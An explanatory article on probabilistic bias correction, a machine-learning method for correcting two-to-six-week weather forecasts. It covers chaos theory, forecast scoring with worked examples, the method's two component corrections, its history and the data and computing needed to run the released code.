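# The open-source MIT and Microsoft correction for weather forecasts two to six weeks ahead: who can run it, and what it offers disaster planning

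## Why is the weather two to six weeks ahead so hard to forecast?

Probabilistic bias correction (PBC) is a machine-learning method that corrects errors in existing weather forecasts for two to six weeks ahead. Researchers from MIT, Microsoft, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and several other institutions published it in *Nature* in October 2026, with open-source code. Winn (2026) explained in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, MIT's announcement of the work, that forecasts beyond two weeks have been so unreliable that energy operators, farmers and emergency officials have had little time to prepare for severe weather.

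Forecasts for this period, which meteorologists call subseasonal, describe the average weather over a week or more rather than the weather on single days. In *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) forecast temperature, rainfall and air pressure for two week-long periods, days 19 to 25 ("week 3") and days 26 to 32 ("week 4").

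### How a model steps forward

A physics-based model (also called a dynamical model) divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. It starts from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and moisture in each cell. It then uses the equations that govern air, heat and water to compute the state of every cell much less than an hour later, and repeats the calculation from that result.

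An AI model uses a neural network instead of the equations. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The network learns from about 40 years of reconstructed weather how one global state leads to the next, usually 6 to 24 hours later, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. ECMWF's AI model for this range, AIFS-SUBS, takes 24-hour steps, so its six-week forecasts require 42 steps in a row. Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, still describes these forecasts as experimental.

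Errors enter this chain through the starting estimate, which is never exact because observations leave gaps, and through the rule for each step, which is never exact either. Chaos theory concerns errors in the starting estimate, while PBC works on errors in the rule.

### The two-week limit

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, found that tiny differences in the starting state can lead to entirely different weather. MIT's announcement places this finding in the 1970s, but the paper dates from 1963, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*. The butterfly image came later, in Lorenz's 1972 lecture *Predictability*, whose subtitle asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The lecture summarised what computer simulations had shown about how errors grow.

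Small errors in the large features of the weather, those that ordinary weather stations can detect, double in about three days. At that rate, an error of 0.1 °C in a large air mass would reach 2.5 °C after two weeks and exceed 60 °C after four. Real errors don't get that large because their growth slows as they increase, and it stops when the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a random day from the same season would be.

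Errors in fine details, such as the position of single clouds, double within hours, and after a day or so they have produced errors in the large features too. Otherwise, better observations would solve much of the problem, since each halving of the starting error would add three days to the forecast. But halving the errors in the fine detail, which Lorenz called "a formidable task", would add hours at most. Lorenz thought this last part of the argument less firmly established than the rest, and concluded only that hopes of predicting two weeks or more ahead were "greatly diminished".

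The two-week figure predates the lecture. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. The figure was an extrapolation from that rate. Later estimates are somewhat longer. In simulations detailed enough to represent storm clouds, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

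Vonich and Hakim then used GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts throughout 2020 until each forecast matched the weather that had followed. With these adjustments, the forecasts kept some skill out to 33 days. But the researchers needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions, and nobody yet knows whether a forecaster could find them in advance. When they gave the same starting conditions to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment had probably compensated for faults in GraphCast.

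Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny differences grow far more slowly in AI models than in physics-based models, which they attribute to training data that lack the smallest and fastest motions. Pangu-Weather stayed skilful for 9.3 days with a 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with a 1-hour step, and errors in the 1-hour version grew much more like those of a physics-based model. Slow error growth in an AI model is therefore weak evidence about the atmosphere, and the true limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast is still debated.

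### What survives in a weekly average

Lorenz also said in the lecture that weekly average temperatures and weekly total rainfall may be predictable at ranges where whole weather patterns are not, a point popular accounts tend to leave out. Lorenz's later paper, *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, likewise set an upper bound on the predictability of "instantaneous weather patterns".

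Averaging helps because it removes the detail that chaos makes unpredictable first. Whether a cold front arrives on Tuesday or Thursday changes the forecast for both days, but it changes the week's average much less. If some slow influence makes a region 1 °C warmer than usual for a month, while passing weather typically moves single days up or down by 4 °C, the extra degree is hard to detect on any one day. Over seven days, the daily swings partly cancel. If each day were independent of the last, the typical swing in the average would be 4 divided by the square root of 7, or about 1.5 °C, and a shift of 1 °C would begin to matter. Real days resemble their neighbours, so the gain is smaller. The forecaster can still say only that a warm week is more likely than usual.

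Judah Cohen, an MIT research scientist who co-wrote the PBC paper, told Winn of the two-week limit, "I never really believed that completely." He argues that the atmosphere could in theory form endless patterns but keeps returning to a few, and that one of these tends to lead to another. He also suspects that the limit's reputation kept researchers from studying longer ranges.

Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, wrongly took this to mean that the new work "challenges 50 years of chaos theory". Lorenz said the matter would be settled by a method that generally gives good day-to-day forecasts two weeks or more ahead. PBC gives probabilities for weekly averages, which Lorenz expressly left open, and does not predict whether it will rain on day 24. Recurring patterns can shift the odds for a coming week even if the sequence of days within it cannot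 be predicted. Cohen's complaint about discouraged researchers may well be fair, but it concerns how people used the limit and is consistent with everything in the 1972 lecture.

### The predictability desert

The slow influences come from parts of the climate system that change over weeks or months. The best known is the ocean. During El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific stays unusually warm for many months, which shifts rainfall and storm tracks in distant regions. The tropical atmosphere also has slow rhythms. The main one is the Madden–Julian oscillation, a zone of heavy cloud and rain that travels eastward around the globe in roughly one to two months. Its current position gives forecasters some idea of where it will be in two or three weeks, and it disturbs winds well outside the tropics. Soil moisture matters mostly in the warm season, when evaporation from wet ground cools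 the air. Dry ground provides less of this cooling, so a dry June can raise the odds of a hot July.

The fourth influence is the stratosphere, the layer above the one where most weather occurs. In winter, strong winds circle the pole there, and when they weaken or stretch out of shape, severe cold can follow further south over the next few weeks. Cohen has spent much of a career studying these Arctic signals. MIT Climate's *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* (2026) credits the team's success in a 2025 forecasting competition partly to Cohen's Arctic diagnostics. However, Guan and colleagues list no such diagnostics among the inputs to PBC, so any benefit it gets from the stratosphere comes through recent weather and the forecasts it corrects.

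None of these influences is strong in most places at most times, so this range is called a "predictability desert". *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"* (Mouatadid, Weyn and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the range at which the starting state of the atmosphere has lost much of its influence and slower forces, such as ocean temperatures, do not yet dominate. Today's weather can help forecast Friday's, and El Niño can help forecast the whole winter, but neither helps much three weeks ahead. In the longer text of the announcement, which Sinclair (2026) reprinted in *MIT Extends Weather Forecasting Window*, Cohen compares most forecasts at this range to rolling dice. El Niño is still one of the few things that help, although Paul wrongly lists it among the forces that make the range unpredictable.

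Guan and colleagues give a second reason this range is hard to forecast, which is error in the models themselves. Small errors at each step build up over several weeks until they hide whatever predictable signal exists. A correction such as PBC can measure and remove errors that a model repeats, but it cannot supply a signal where none exists.

### Ensembles, climatology and systematic error

Since nobody knows the exact starting state, forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starts. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF has issued an ensemble of 101 runs every day since late June 2023. If 30 of the 101 runs predict an unusually warm week for a town, the raw forecast probability is about 30%.

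"Unusually warm" means warm compared with climatology, the record of past weather for the place and time of year. For the week beginning 10 July in an imaginary town, Guan and colleagues would collect the average temperature of that week, and of the weeks beginning two and four days earlier and later, in each of the past 20 years. They would sort these 100 values from coldest to warmest and divide them into five groups of 20, which gives five equally likely ranges, or quintiles. If the cuts fall at 20, 22, 23 and 25 °C, a week that averages 26 °C is in the top quintile. A forecast based only on this record would give each quintile a 20% chance, and a subseasonal forecast has to beat that baseline.

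To learn how a model errs, forecasters run its current version for past dates, producing "hindcasts", and compare the results with what happened. Each date ECMWF produces hindcasts, it makes 11 runs for the same time of year in each of the previous 20 years, 220 in all. Guan and colleagues compare the hindcasts with ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past global weather.

If three-week hindcasts for the town in mid-July average 24.5 °C, and ERA5 has 22.5 °C for the same weeks, the model runs 2 °C too warm at that range and season. This error is systematic, meaning that it keeps the same direction from year to year, whereas errors from chaos can be in either direction. It can build up from small daily errors. A model that adds 0.06 °C too much each day, with nothing to offset it, is almost 2 °C too warm after 32 days. Extra runs do not help, because they all share the same fault, and too many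 land in the top quintile. ECMWF routinely corrects for this in a simple way, by comparing each forecast with quintiles from the model's own hindcasts. PBC learns a more detailed correction from past forecasts and observations.

### How to score a forecast made of probabilities

One week cannot prove a forecast of 30% right or wrong. Guan and colleagues therefore use the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), which compares a forecast with climatology. For a single place and week it is

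$$\text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{RPS}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{RPS}_{\text{climatology}}}, \qquad \text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (F_k - O_k)^2$$

Here $F_k$ is the probability that the week will fall in quintile $k$ or a lower one, and $O_k$ is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. A lower RPS is better. Because the probabilities are cumulative, a forecast that favours the fourth quintile scores better when the fifth occurs than when the first does. An RPSS of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than climatology, and a negative value is worse than climatology.

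Consider a forecast that gives the five quintiles, from coldest to warmest, chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. Its cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 1. Those of climatology are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the week turns out to be in the top quintile, the observed values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the scores are

$$\text{climatology: } 0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.8^2 + 0^2 = 1.20$$

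$$\text{forecast: } 0.10^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.70^2 + 0^2 = 0.765$$

The skill is 1 − 0.765/1.20, or 0.36. If the bottom quintile occurs instead, all five observed values are 1. Climatology again scores 1.20, the forecast scores 1.765, and the skill is −0.47. The same sum for each possible outcome gives:

| Quintile that occurs | Forecast chance | Climatology's RPS | Forecast's RPS | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
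| Lowest | 10% | 1.20 | 1.765 | −0.47 |
| Second | 15% | 0.60 | 0.965 | −0.61 |
| Middle | 20% | 0.40 | 0.465 | −0.16 |
| Fourth | 25% | 0.60 | 0.365 | 0.39 |
| Highest | 30% | 1.20 | 0.765 | 0.36 |

Now suppose the forecast's odds are exactly right, so that over many such weeks the top quintile occurs 30% of the time and the other quintiles also occur as often as forecast. The forecast still does worse than climatology in 45 weeks out of 100. Its average RPS is 0.735, against 0.80 for climatology, a skill of only 0.08. Good and bad weeks nearly cancel, even though no forecaster could have done better with the information available.

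Skill averaged over the whole globe is even lower. Guan and colleagues sum the area-weighted scores of all grid cells before dividing, then average the result over many dates. If only a quarter of the world had a signal as strong as the one in the example, and the forecast correctly used climatology elsewhere, global skill would be 0.02, and a method that doubled it would reach only 0.04.

A tilt towards warm weeks can also be false. If the forecast above comes from a model that runs too warm, and all five quintiles are actually equally likely, its average RPS is 0.865 and its skill is −0.08. Removing the false tilt would raise the skill by 0.08, as much as finding a real signal of the same size.

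## How does probabilistic bias correction change a forecast?

PBC corrects a weather model's finished forecast without changing the model. It converts the forecast into probabilities, then adjusts them according to how earlier forecasts for the same place compared with the weather that followed. PBC is a form of machine learning, but it contains no neural network. Guan and colleagues built it from two small corrections that run separately on the same forecast. Debias++ subtracts an average error, and Persistence++ is a linear regression. PBC averages the two results to produce the final forecast.

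The examples below use invented numbers for one town in the week beginning 10 July. The limits between the town's temperature quintiles are again 20, 22, 23 and 25 °C, but this time the model's forecasts are only slightly too warm.

### From 101 runs to four probabilities

PBC starts with the share of runs that fall below each limit between quintiles, or the cumulative probability $F_k$. Five quintiles have four limits, so four numbers describe the whole forecast for one place and week. Suppose that 10 of the 101 runs predict an average below 20 °C, 25 below 22 °C, 40 below 23 °C and 61 below 25 °C. The cumulative probabilities are then 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60. The other 40 runs predict an average of 25 °C or more, so the raw forecast gives a 40% chance of a week in the top fifth, twice the usual 20%.

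In practice, the "town" is a grid cell 1.5° across, or about 165 km each way at the equator. PBC corrects each cell using that cell's own record, and it corrects temperature, rainfall and pressure separately. The number of ranges can be changed. For extreme weather, Guan and colleagues use 20 ranges of 5% each, with 19 limits instead of four, but follow the same steps.

PBC corrects cumulative probabilities because the ranked probability score (RPS) is calculated from their squared errors. Reducing the squared error at each category limit therefore improves the score directly. Many other methods correct the predicted temperature or rainfall instead, which improves the probabilities only indirectly.

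### The correction that ECMWF already makes

ECMWF's routine correction leaves the forecast runs unchanged and adjusts the quintile limits instead. It uses hindcasts from nine dates: the latest one on or before the target date, the four before that and the four after. At 220 runs per date, this gives 1,980 values, whose quintile limits describe the model's own climate.

Since the model runs slightly warm in the town, its top limit might be 25.6 °C instead of 25 °C. If 66 of today's 101 runs are below 25.6 °C, the corrected probability of a week below the limit is 0.65, and the chance of a top-fifth week falls from 40% to 35%. The correction assumes that a week that is unusually warm for the model will probably be unusually warm for the town too.

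This removes a constant warm or cold error. It also helps if the model's summers vary too little, because the model's quintile limits are then closer together than the real ones. But it uses no observations, so it cannot show whether the weeks the model forecast to be warm were actually warm. If a model's hot forecasts came true no more often than its cool ones, the routine correction would still produce forecasts that strongly favoured one quintile, and these would score worse than climatology on average.

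### Debias++: subtracting the average error

Debias++ compares past forecasts with past weather. For each limit, it takes the average probability that the model gave at this time of year over the past 20 years, and the share of those weeks that really fell below the limit. The difference is the average error, which it subtracts from today's forecast:

$$F_k^{\text{corrected}} = F_k^{\text{today}} - \left(\overline{F}_k - \overline{O}_k\right)$$

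Suppose that the model has on average given a probability of 0.75 that the town's week would stay below the top fifth, and that 0.82 of the weeks did. The average error is −0.07. Today's forecast of 0.60 therefore becomes 0.67, and the chance of a top-fifth week falls from 40 to 33%. Each limit has its own correction:

| Limit | Average past forecast | Share of weeks below it | Today's raw forecast | After Debias++ |
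|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 22 °C | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 23 °C | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 25 °C | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The limit should cut off exactly 80% of weeks, but 82% fell below it. The share can differ from 80% because Guan and colleagues judge each past week against limits from earlier years. A hindcast for 2010, for example, uses limits from the 20 years before 2010. In a place that is warming, more than a fifth of weeks will exceed limits from earlier years, and if the model underestimates that trend, the average error will include the shortfall.

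Debias++ also selects which dates count as "this time of year", using a window of 14, 28 or 35 days. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the method, counts these days on each side of the target date, so the full windows span 29, 57 and 71 days.

A narrow window uses only weeks that closely resemble mid-July, but it contains fewer weeks, so chance affects the result more. Over 20 years, the 29-day window holds about 83 separate weeks. If those weeks were independent, chance alone would typically move an observed share of 80% up or down by more than 4 percentage points, which is over half the size of the correction in the example. The 71-day window holds about 200 weeks, which reduces the typical chance movement to just under 3 points, but it mixes early June with mid-August, when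 the model's errors may differ.

Debias++ compares the average RPS that each of the three windows produced over the three years before the target date, and uses the window with the lowest. The choice can change with the model or the season. The algorithm can also average forecasts issued on several successive days, but Guan and colleagues set that number to one throughout, so it uses only the newest forecast.

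A fixed subtraction is limited because it moves every forecast by the same amount. A forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.67 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.97. One of 0.96 would become 1.03, which is impossible, so Debias++ cuts it to 1, and the corrected forecast then rules out a hot week. If the model tends to be overconfident, with forecasts that swing between 0.50 and 1 when the true chance varies only between 0.75 and 0.85, subtracting a constant does not reduce the swings.

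### Persistence++: how much weight does the forecast deserve?

Persistence++ can reduce them. It uses ordinary least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a straight-line relationship, to learn how strongly the forecast and other information should influence the result. For each cell and limit it fits the equation

$$F_k^{\text{corrected}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_k + \beta_2 O_k^{\text{recent}} + \beta_3 O_k^{\text{earlier}} + \beta_4 F_k$$

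$F_k$ is the model's forecast. $C_k$ is climatology, here the share of the past 20 years in which the week with the same date fell below the limit. The two $O_k$ terms describe recent weather, and each is 1 if a certain past week fell below its limit and 0 otherwise. The regression sets the five weights $\beta$ to minimize squared error over the training record.

The recent weeks must end before the forecast goes out. In the paper's algorithm, they begin on days $t - \ell - 6$ and $t - 2\ell - 5$, where $t$ is the first day of the target week and $\ell$ is the number of that day in the forecast, counting the day of issue as day 1. For week 3, $\ell$ is 19, so the two weeks begin 25 and 43 days before the target week. If the target week begins on 10 July, the forecast goes out on 22 June. The more recent week runs from 15 to 21 June, the last complete week before the forecast, and the earlier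 one runs from 28 May to 3 June. For a week 4 forecast, the more recent week is also the last complete one before the day of issue, and the earlier week begins 25 days before the more recent one.

Suppose that the town's fitted equation for the top limit is

$$0.27 + 0.20\,C + 0.04\,O^{\text{recent}} + 0.02\,O^{\text{earlier}} + 0.40\,F$$

In 15 of the past 20 years the week stayed below the top fifth, so $C$ is 0.75. The week of 15 June was in the top fifth, so its term is 0, and the week of 28 May was not, so its term is 1. The forecast $F$ is 0.65, the value after ECMWF's routine correction. The result is

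$$0.27 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.02 + 0.26 = 0.70$$

and the chance of a top-fifth week is 30%. Had mid-June been cooler, the recent term would have added 0.04 and the chance would have been 26%. This is the oldest rule in forecasting, that the weather will stay as it is, with a weight that depends on how well the rule has worked in that cell.

The weight on the forecast matters most. With a weight of 0.40, a forecast of 0.65, which is 15 percentage points below the usual 0.80, lowers the result by only 6 points. The weight would be close to 1 if the model's past forecasts had matched the true odds exactly, and close to 0 if they had borne no relation to the weather. With a weight near 0, the output would depend almost entirely on climatology and recent weather. This weighting is how PBC can turn forecasts that score worse than climatology into ones that score slightly better than it, even when the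 original forecasts contain little useful information.

PBC trains on hindcasts, which are noisier than the current forecasts it corrects because they have 11 runs rather than 101. When the true chance of an event is 50%, the share of runs that predict it is typically off by about 15 percentage points with 11 runs and 5 points with 101. This noise lowers the weight that a regression assigns to the forecasts, so PBC probably gives the larger ensemble somewhat less weight than it should.

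For ECMWF's temperature and pressure forecasts, Persistence++ starts from the routinely corrected probabilities, as in the example, so PBC includes the routine correction. For ECMWF's rainfall forecasts, it starts from the raw count, which makes sense because the routine correction lowers their skill. Persistence++ also starts from the raw count for PoET, a neural network that has already corrected the individual runs. Debias++ always starts from the raw count.

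### Putting the probabilities in order

PBC corrects each limit separately, so the results can contradict one another. For example, it might give a 30% chance of a week below 20 °C and a 28% chance of one below 22 °C. Every week below 20 °C is also below 22 °C, so these figures would imply a −2% chance of a week between the two limits.

PBC corrects this with isotonic regression, which replaces the numbers with the closest sequence that never decreases. For example, 0.30 followed by 0.28 becomes 0.29 followed by 0.29.

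Guan and colleagues point out that this step cannot make the score worse, whatever the weather does. The reason is that the observed values are always in order themselves. A week can be below both limits, above both, or between them, and in each case the repaired pair has a smaller squared error:

| What happens | Observed values | Error of 0.30, 0.28 | Error of 0.29, 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week below 20 °C | 1, 1 | 1.0084 | 1.0082 |
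| Week between 20 and 22 °C | 0, 1 | 0.6084 | 0.5882 |
| Week at 22 °C or above | 0, 0 | 0.1684 | 0.1682 |

The original pair could do better only if the observed values were 1 and then 0, which is impossible because any week below 20 °C is also below 22 °C. In practice, the step changes the scores very little because Debias++ and Persistence++ usually produce probabilities that are already in order.

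### Averaging the two corrections

The last step is a plain average, with equal weight for Debias++ and Persistence++. For the town's top limit this gives (0.67 + 0.70)/2 = 0.685, or a 31.5% chance of a top-fifth week. If Persistence++ gives 0.17, 0.35 and 0.53 at the other limits, the complete forecast changes as follows:

| Quintile | Raw forecast | Debias++ | Persistence++ | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
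| Lowest | 10% | 18% | 17% | 17.5% |
| Second | 15% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Middle | 15% | 15% | 18% | 16.5% |
| Fourth | 20% | 16% | 17% | 16.5% |
| Highest | 40% | 33% | 30% | 31.5% |

The corrected forecast still favours a hot week, but it puts the chance at about 30%, compared with 40% in the raw forecast and the usual 20%.

Averaging the two forecasts is a cautious choice because the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean of their squared errors. The further apart the forecasts are, the greater this advantage. The better forecast in a given week can still be more accurate than the average, but nobody knows beforehand which one that will be.

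Guan and colleagues also tested Debias++ and Persistence++ separately. Each improved on the raw ECMWF forecast for temperature, rainfall and pressure in both weeks. Persistence++ alone was also significantly better than the routinely corrected forecast in every case except pressure in week 4, while the gains from Debias++ were smaller. With PoET as the input, Debias++ improved every forecast, and Persistence++ helped even more with rainfall. This suggests that much of PBC's improvement over the routine correction comes from weighing the forecast against recent weather and climatology, and less from removing a constant error.

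### Learning again every day

Guan and colleagues retrain PBC for each day's forecast, so it has no final, fixed set of weights. They use only the forecasts and observations that would have been available on that day. For a forecast issued on 22 June, they can train PBC only on weeks that ended by 21 June.

They followed the same rule when they tested PBC on past years. To correct a forecast for July 2018, the method could use only what forecasters could have known in June 2018. If it had learned from the full record up to 2024, some of its apparent skill would have come from weather that had not yet happened. The rule also covers the choice of window in Debias++, which depends on the three years before the target date.

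Retraining also helps the correction keep up with upgrades to ECMWF's model, which may remove old errors and introduce new ones. New hindcasts soon show what the upgraded model would have forecast over the past 20 years. Mouatadid and colleagues designed their earlier method to use these hindcasts as they appear, so that it benefits from improvements to the model and corrects the errors that remain.

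### From a forecasting contest to PBC

The method goes back to the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, a competition to improve forecasts for water managers. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams and water projects in the western states, and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, began it in April 2017. Every two weeks for a year, contestants predicted average temperature and total rainfall at 514 points in the western United States, for days 15 to 28 and days 29 to 42. To qualify for a prize, they had to beat both a corrected version of CFSv2, the US government's model, and a simple formula that extrapolated from the previous two weeks of weather.

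Contestants in the Rodeo predicted departures from normal and did not have to give probabilities. Their score measured how well the pattern on the predicted map matched the pattern on the observed map, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Doubling every predicted departure would not have changed the score, so contestants could not raise it by judging how large a departure would be or how likely it was.

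In *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning* (2018), Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues describe the system they developed for the Rodeo. Three of the five authors, Paulo Orenstein, Judah Cohen and Lester Mackey, later worked on PBC. The Rodeo supplied no training data, so the team assembled and released its own dataset.

Like PBC, their system averaged two regressions, but one was much more complex than anything in PBC. That regression started with 20 to 23 possible predictors, including Pacific Ocean temperatures, sea ice, the state of the Madden–Julian oscillation, stratospheric winds and forecasts from several physics-based models. For each target date, it removed the least useful predictor, refitted the equations, and repeated this until removing another would have reduced accuracy too much. The other regression used only past values of the variable being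 forecast, including those that followed the most similar patterns in earlier years.

Each regression alone beat the corrected CFSv2, including the one that used no data on oceans or the stratosphere. The average of their forecasts scored higher than the best Rodeo contestant for both temperature and rainfall at both ranges. Hwang and colleagues also tested an average that included the corrected CFSv2. Over 2011 to 2018, its skill was 40–50% higher than that of the corrected CFSv2 alone for temperature and 129–169% higher for rainfall.

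Later methods were simpler. In *Learned Benchmarks for Subseasonal Forecasting*, Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues built a toolkit of small models that outperformed both the forecasts in official use and more complicated neural networks. One of them, Climatology++, did not use the weather model. It predicted the typical weather for the time of year, using recent results to choose how many days around the target date to include.

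Adaptive bias correction (ABC), which the team published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, is the direct forerunner of PBC. It averages Climatology++, an early version of Persistence++, and Dynamical++, the predecessor of Debias++. Dynamical++'s window was also chosen based on errors from the preceding three years, but there were more options, and it could average forecasts from up to 42 issue dates. The researchers no longer used ocean and stratosphere data as predictors, only to explain afterwards when ABC had worked well.

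Mouatadid and colleagues applied ABC to forecasts from eight physics-based models over the contiguous United States for 2018 to 2021, and it improved the forecasts from all eight. With ECMWF as the input, skill rose by 60–90% for temperature, from a baseline of 0.18–0.25, and by 40–69% for rainfall, from a baseline of 0.11–0.15. Skill here is the Rodeo's pattern score, so these figures are not comparable with the RPSS values reported for PBC.

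ABC corrected a single predicted value for each place, such as a temperature. To obtain probabilities, the researchers learned the correction from the ensemble average and applied it to every run, which shifts all the runs together without changing their spread. Suppose a model is right on average but its weekly temperatures vary too little, so it gives the lowest and highest fifths an average chance of 12% each instead of 20%. The average temperature needs no correction, so ABC would leave these chances unchanged. Debias++ would add 8 percentage points to each.

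Mouatadid and colleagues wrote in the ABC paper that a method would ideally correct the distribution itself and optimise a score for probabilities. PBC now does both.

### What a correction cannot supply

Over 20 years, errors from chaos largely cancel, leaving Debias++ little to subtract. Some repeated errors can also cancel. For example, a model might underestimate the chance of a hot week by 10 percentage points during El Niño and overestimate it by 10 points at other times. If both situations are equally common in the record, the average error is zero, and Debias++ changes neither forecast. Persistence++ has no term for El Niño either, so it could detect the difference only through El Niño's effect on recent local weather.

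Some evidence suggests that errors do depend on the state of the climate in this way. Mouatadid and colleagues looked for conditions where ABC did especially well, such as particular phases of the Madden–Julian oscillation. In rainfall forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 combined, ABC scored 0.21 over all dates and the routine correction scored 0.15. On the one-third of dates with at least four favourable conditions, ABC scored 0.25 and the routine correction 0.08. The researchers identified the favourable conditions using the same forecasts they scored, so the true contrast is probably smaller. Still, it suggests that a correction that accounted for the current climate state might do better than one that uses the same average in all conditions.

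Correcting forecasts is harder in a changing climate, because past errors become a poorer guide to present ones. ABC reduced the US model's wet error from 8.3 mm per two weeks to −0.5 mm, but reduced ECMWF's dry error only from 8.1 to 6.2 mm. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may reflect recent regional shifts, such as lower rainfall in the southeastern United States. Daily retraining adds the newest weeks to the record, but each new year counts for only a twentieth of a 20-year average.

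PBC also cannot make up for a signal that the model misses. If the winds around the pole break down in January and the model fails to predict the cold that follows, the corrected forecast will miss it too, unless the cold already shows in recent local weather. Mouatadid and colleagues wrote of ABC that correction "is no substitute for improved understanding" of what makes the weather predictable, and the same applies to PBC.

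## What was released, and what does it take to run it?

PBC corrects another model's forecasts, so running the released code requires an ensemble forecast to correct, hindcasts from the same model and a record of recent weather. The correction takes little computing. Getting complete data on time is harder, and was among the main difficulties the researchers reported.

### Code, but no forecast service

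Guan and colleagues posted their preprint in April 2026 and stated in it that open-source code was available in the "pbc" repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Nature* published the paper on 14 October that year.

The release covers the method and the experiments in the paper. An AI weather model normally also needs a file of trained weights, because training takes a lot of computing. Such a file is less necessary for PBC, because each user recomputes its weights every day.

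The team has produced live forecasts for AI Weather Quest, ECMWF's subseasonal forecasting competition. But the team's page about its entry, MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest*, has only scores and links to the preprint, slides and a project page. It has no map of the coming weeks for emergency managers, so someone has to run the code and turn the results into a public forecast.

The repository is in the GitHub account of Soukayna Mouatadid, one of the two lead authors. ECMWF hosts the code for PoET and for training AIFS-SUBS, the two AI systems whose forecasts the team also corrected. A weather service using PBC would depend on a small group of researchers for updates unless its own programmers took over the code.

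Open-source licences allow anyone to use and change code, but some require users to publish their changes. A company that wants to build PBC into a product should first check whether its licence does. The code's licence doesn't cover the weather data, which have their own terms.

### More than MIT and Microsoft

News reports tend to name one or two institutions. The Czech news site Novinky.cz, for example, credited Microsoft in its headline, *Microsoft představil nový nástroj, který má zlepšit předpovědi počasí* (2026), and mentioned the others only as partners. The preprint has 13 authors:

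| Institution | Authors |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, including Microsoft Research | Haiyu Dong, Zekun Ni, Jeremy Berman, Jonathan Weyn, Alex Lu, Lester Mackey |
| ECMWF | Jakob Schloer, Joshua Talib |
| Harvard College | Hannah Guan |
| University of Toronto | Soukayna Mouatadid |
| IMPA, Brazil's national mathematics institute | Paulo Orenstein |
| MIT, and Atmospheric and Environmental Research, a company | Judah Cohen |
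| Rhiza Research, a company | Genevieve Flaspohler |

Only one author on this list is at MIT, and the lead authors are a Harvard undergraduate and a Toronto postdoctoral researcher. The work is probably credited to MIT and Microsoft because the two corresponding authors are Cohen at MIT and Mackey at Microsoft. By October, Berman had a new affiliation, the data company DTN, according to Winn.

Microsoft has a project page on subseasonal forecasting, which describes the models behind the earlier method, ABC, as "low-cost".

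ECMWF supplies the main forecasts that PBC corrects, employs two of the paper's authors (Talib and Schloer) and runs the competition that the team entered. Talib also helped write the paper that introduced the competition, but neither researcher belonged to MicroEnsemble, the ten-person team that competed. The same ten people wrote the conference abstract in which Mouatadid and colleagues presented PBC in spring 2026, so ECMWF's researchers may have joined the work later.

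### Producing the forecasts that PBC corrects

The PBC correction runs without a supercomputer, but ECMWF still needs one for the 101 daily runs of its physics-based model and for the hindcasts, which are simulations of past weather. Since late 2024, it has made 220 hindcast runs about every second day. This adds an average of 110 runs a day, so hindcasts account for more than half of the model runs behind a corrected forecast.

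ECMWF makes these runs anyway, so using PBC adds nothing to their cost. But PBC users can't replace the runs, and if ECMWF stopped producing hindcasts, PBC would have no up-to-date record of the model's errors to learn from.

AI models reduce the computing required. The Rockefeller Foundation's *New Report Warns AI Could Close a 70-Year Gap in Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a 10-day AI forecast takes minutes on a single chip. A subseasonal ensemble takes much longer because it needs many runs, each covering several weeks. To test PBC on AIFS-SUBS, Guan and colleagues made 100 runs for each of 179 dates in 2025. For each date, they also made 10 hindcast runs for each of the previous 20 years, adding 200 runs. The total was 53,700 runs, each needing 32 daily steps to reach the end of week 4.

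As a rough estimate, if AIFS-SUBS needed two minutes of computing for every ten days of forecast, one run to day 32 would take 6.4 minutes. The 300 runs for a single date would take 32 hours on one chip, or four hours on eight. Preparing the hindcasts in advance would leave about 11 hours of work on one chip for the day's forecast. Many institutions could manage this, but the correction needs far less computing.

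The AI route also depends on supercomputers, which train the models and produce the starting conditions for forecasts. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes ECMWF software that runs the trained models on machines like desktop computers, and can run some smaller models on a laptop. The software and starting conditions are free to download.

### Retraining PBC each day

Guan and colleagues call PBC "lightweight" and "inexpensive" compared with producing an ensemble. Their preprint doesn't include a run time, but the size of the calculation gives a rough idea of it.

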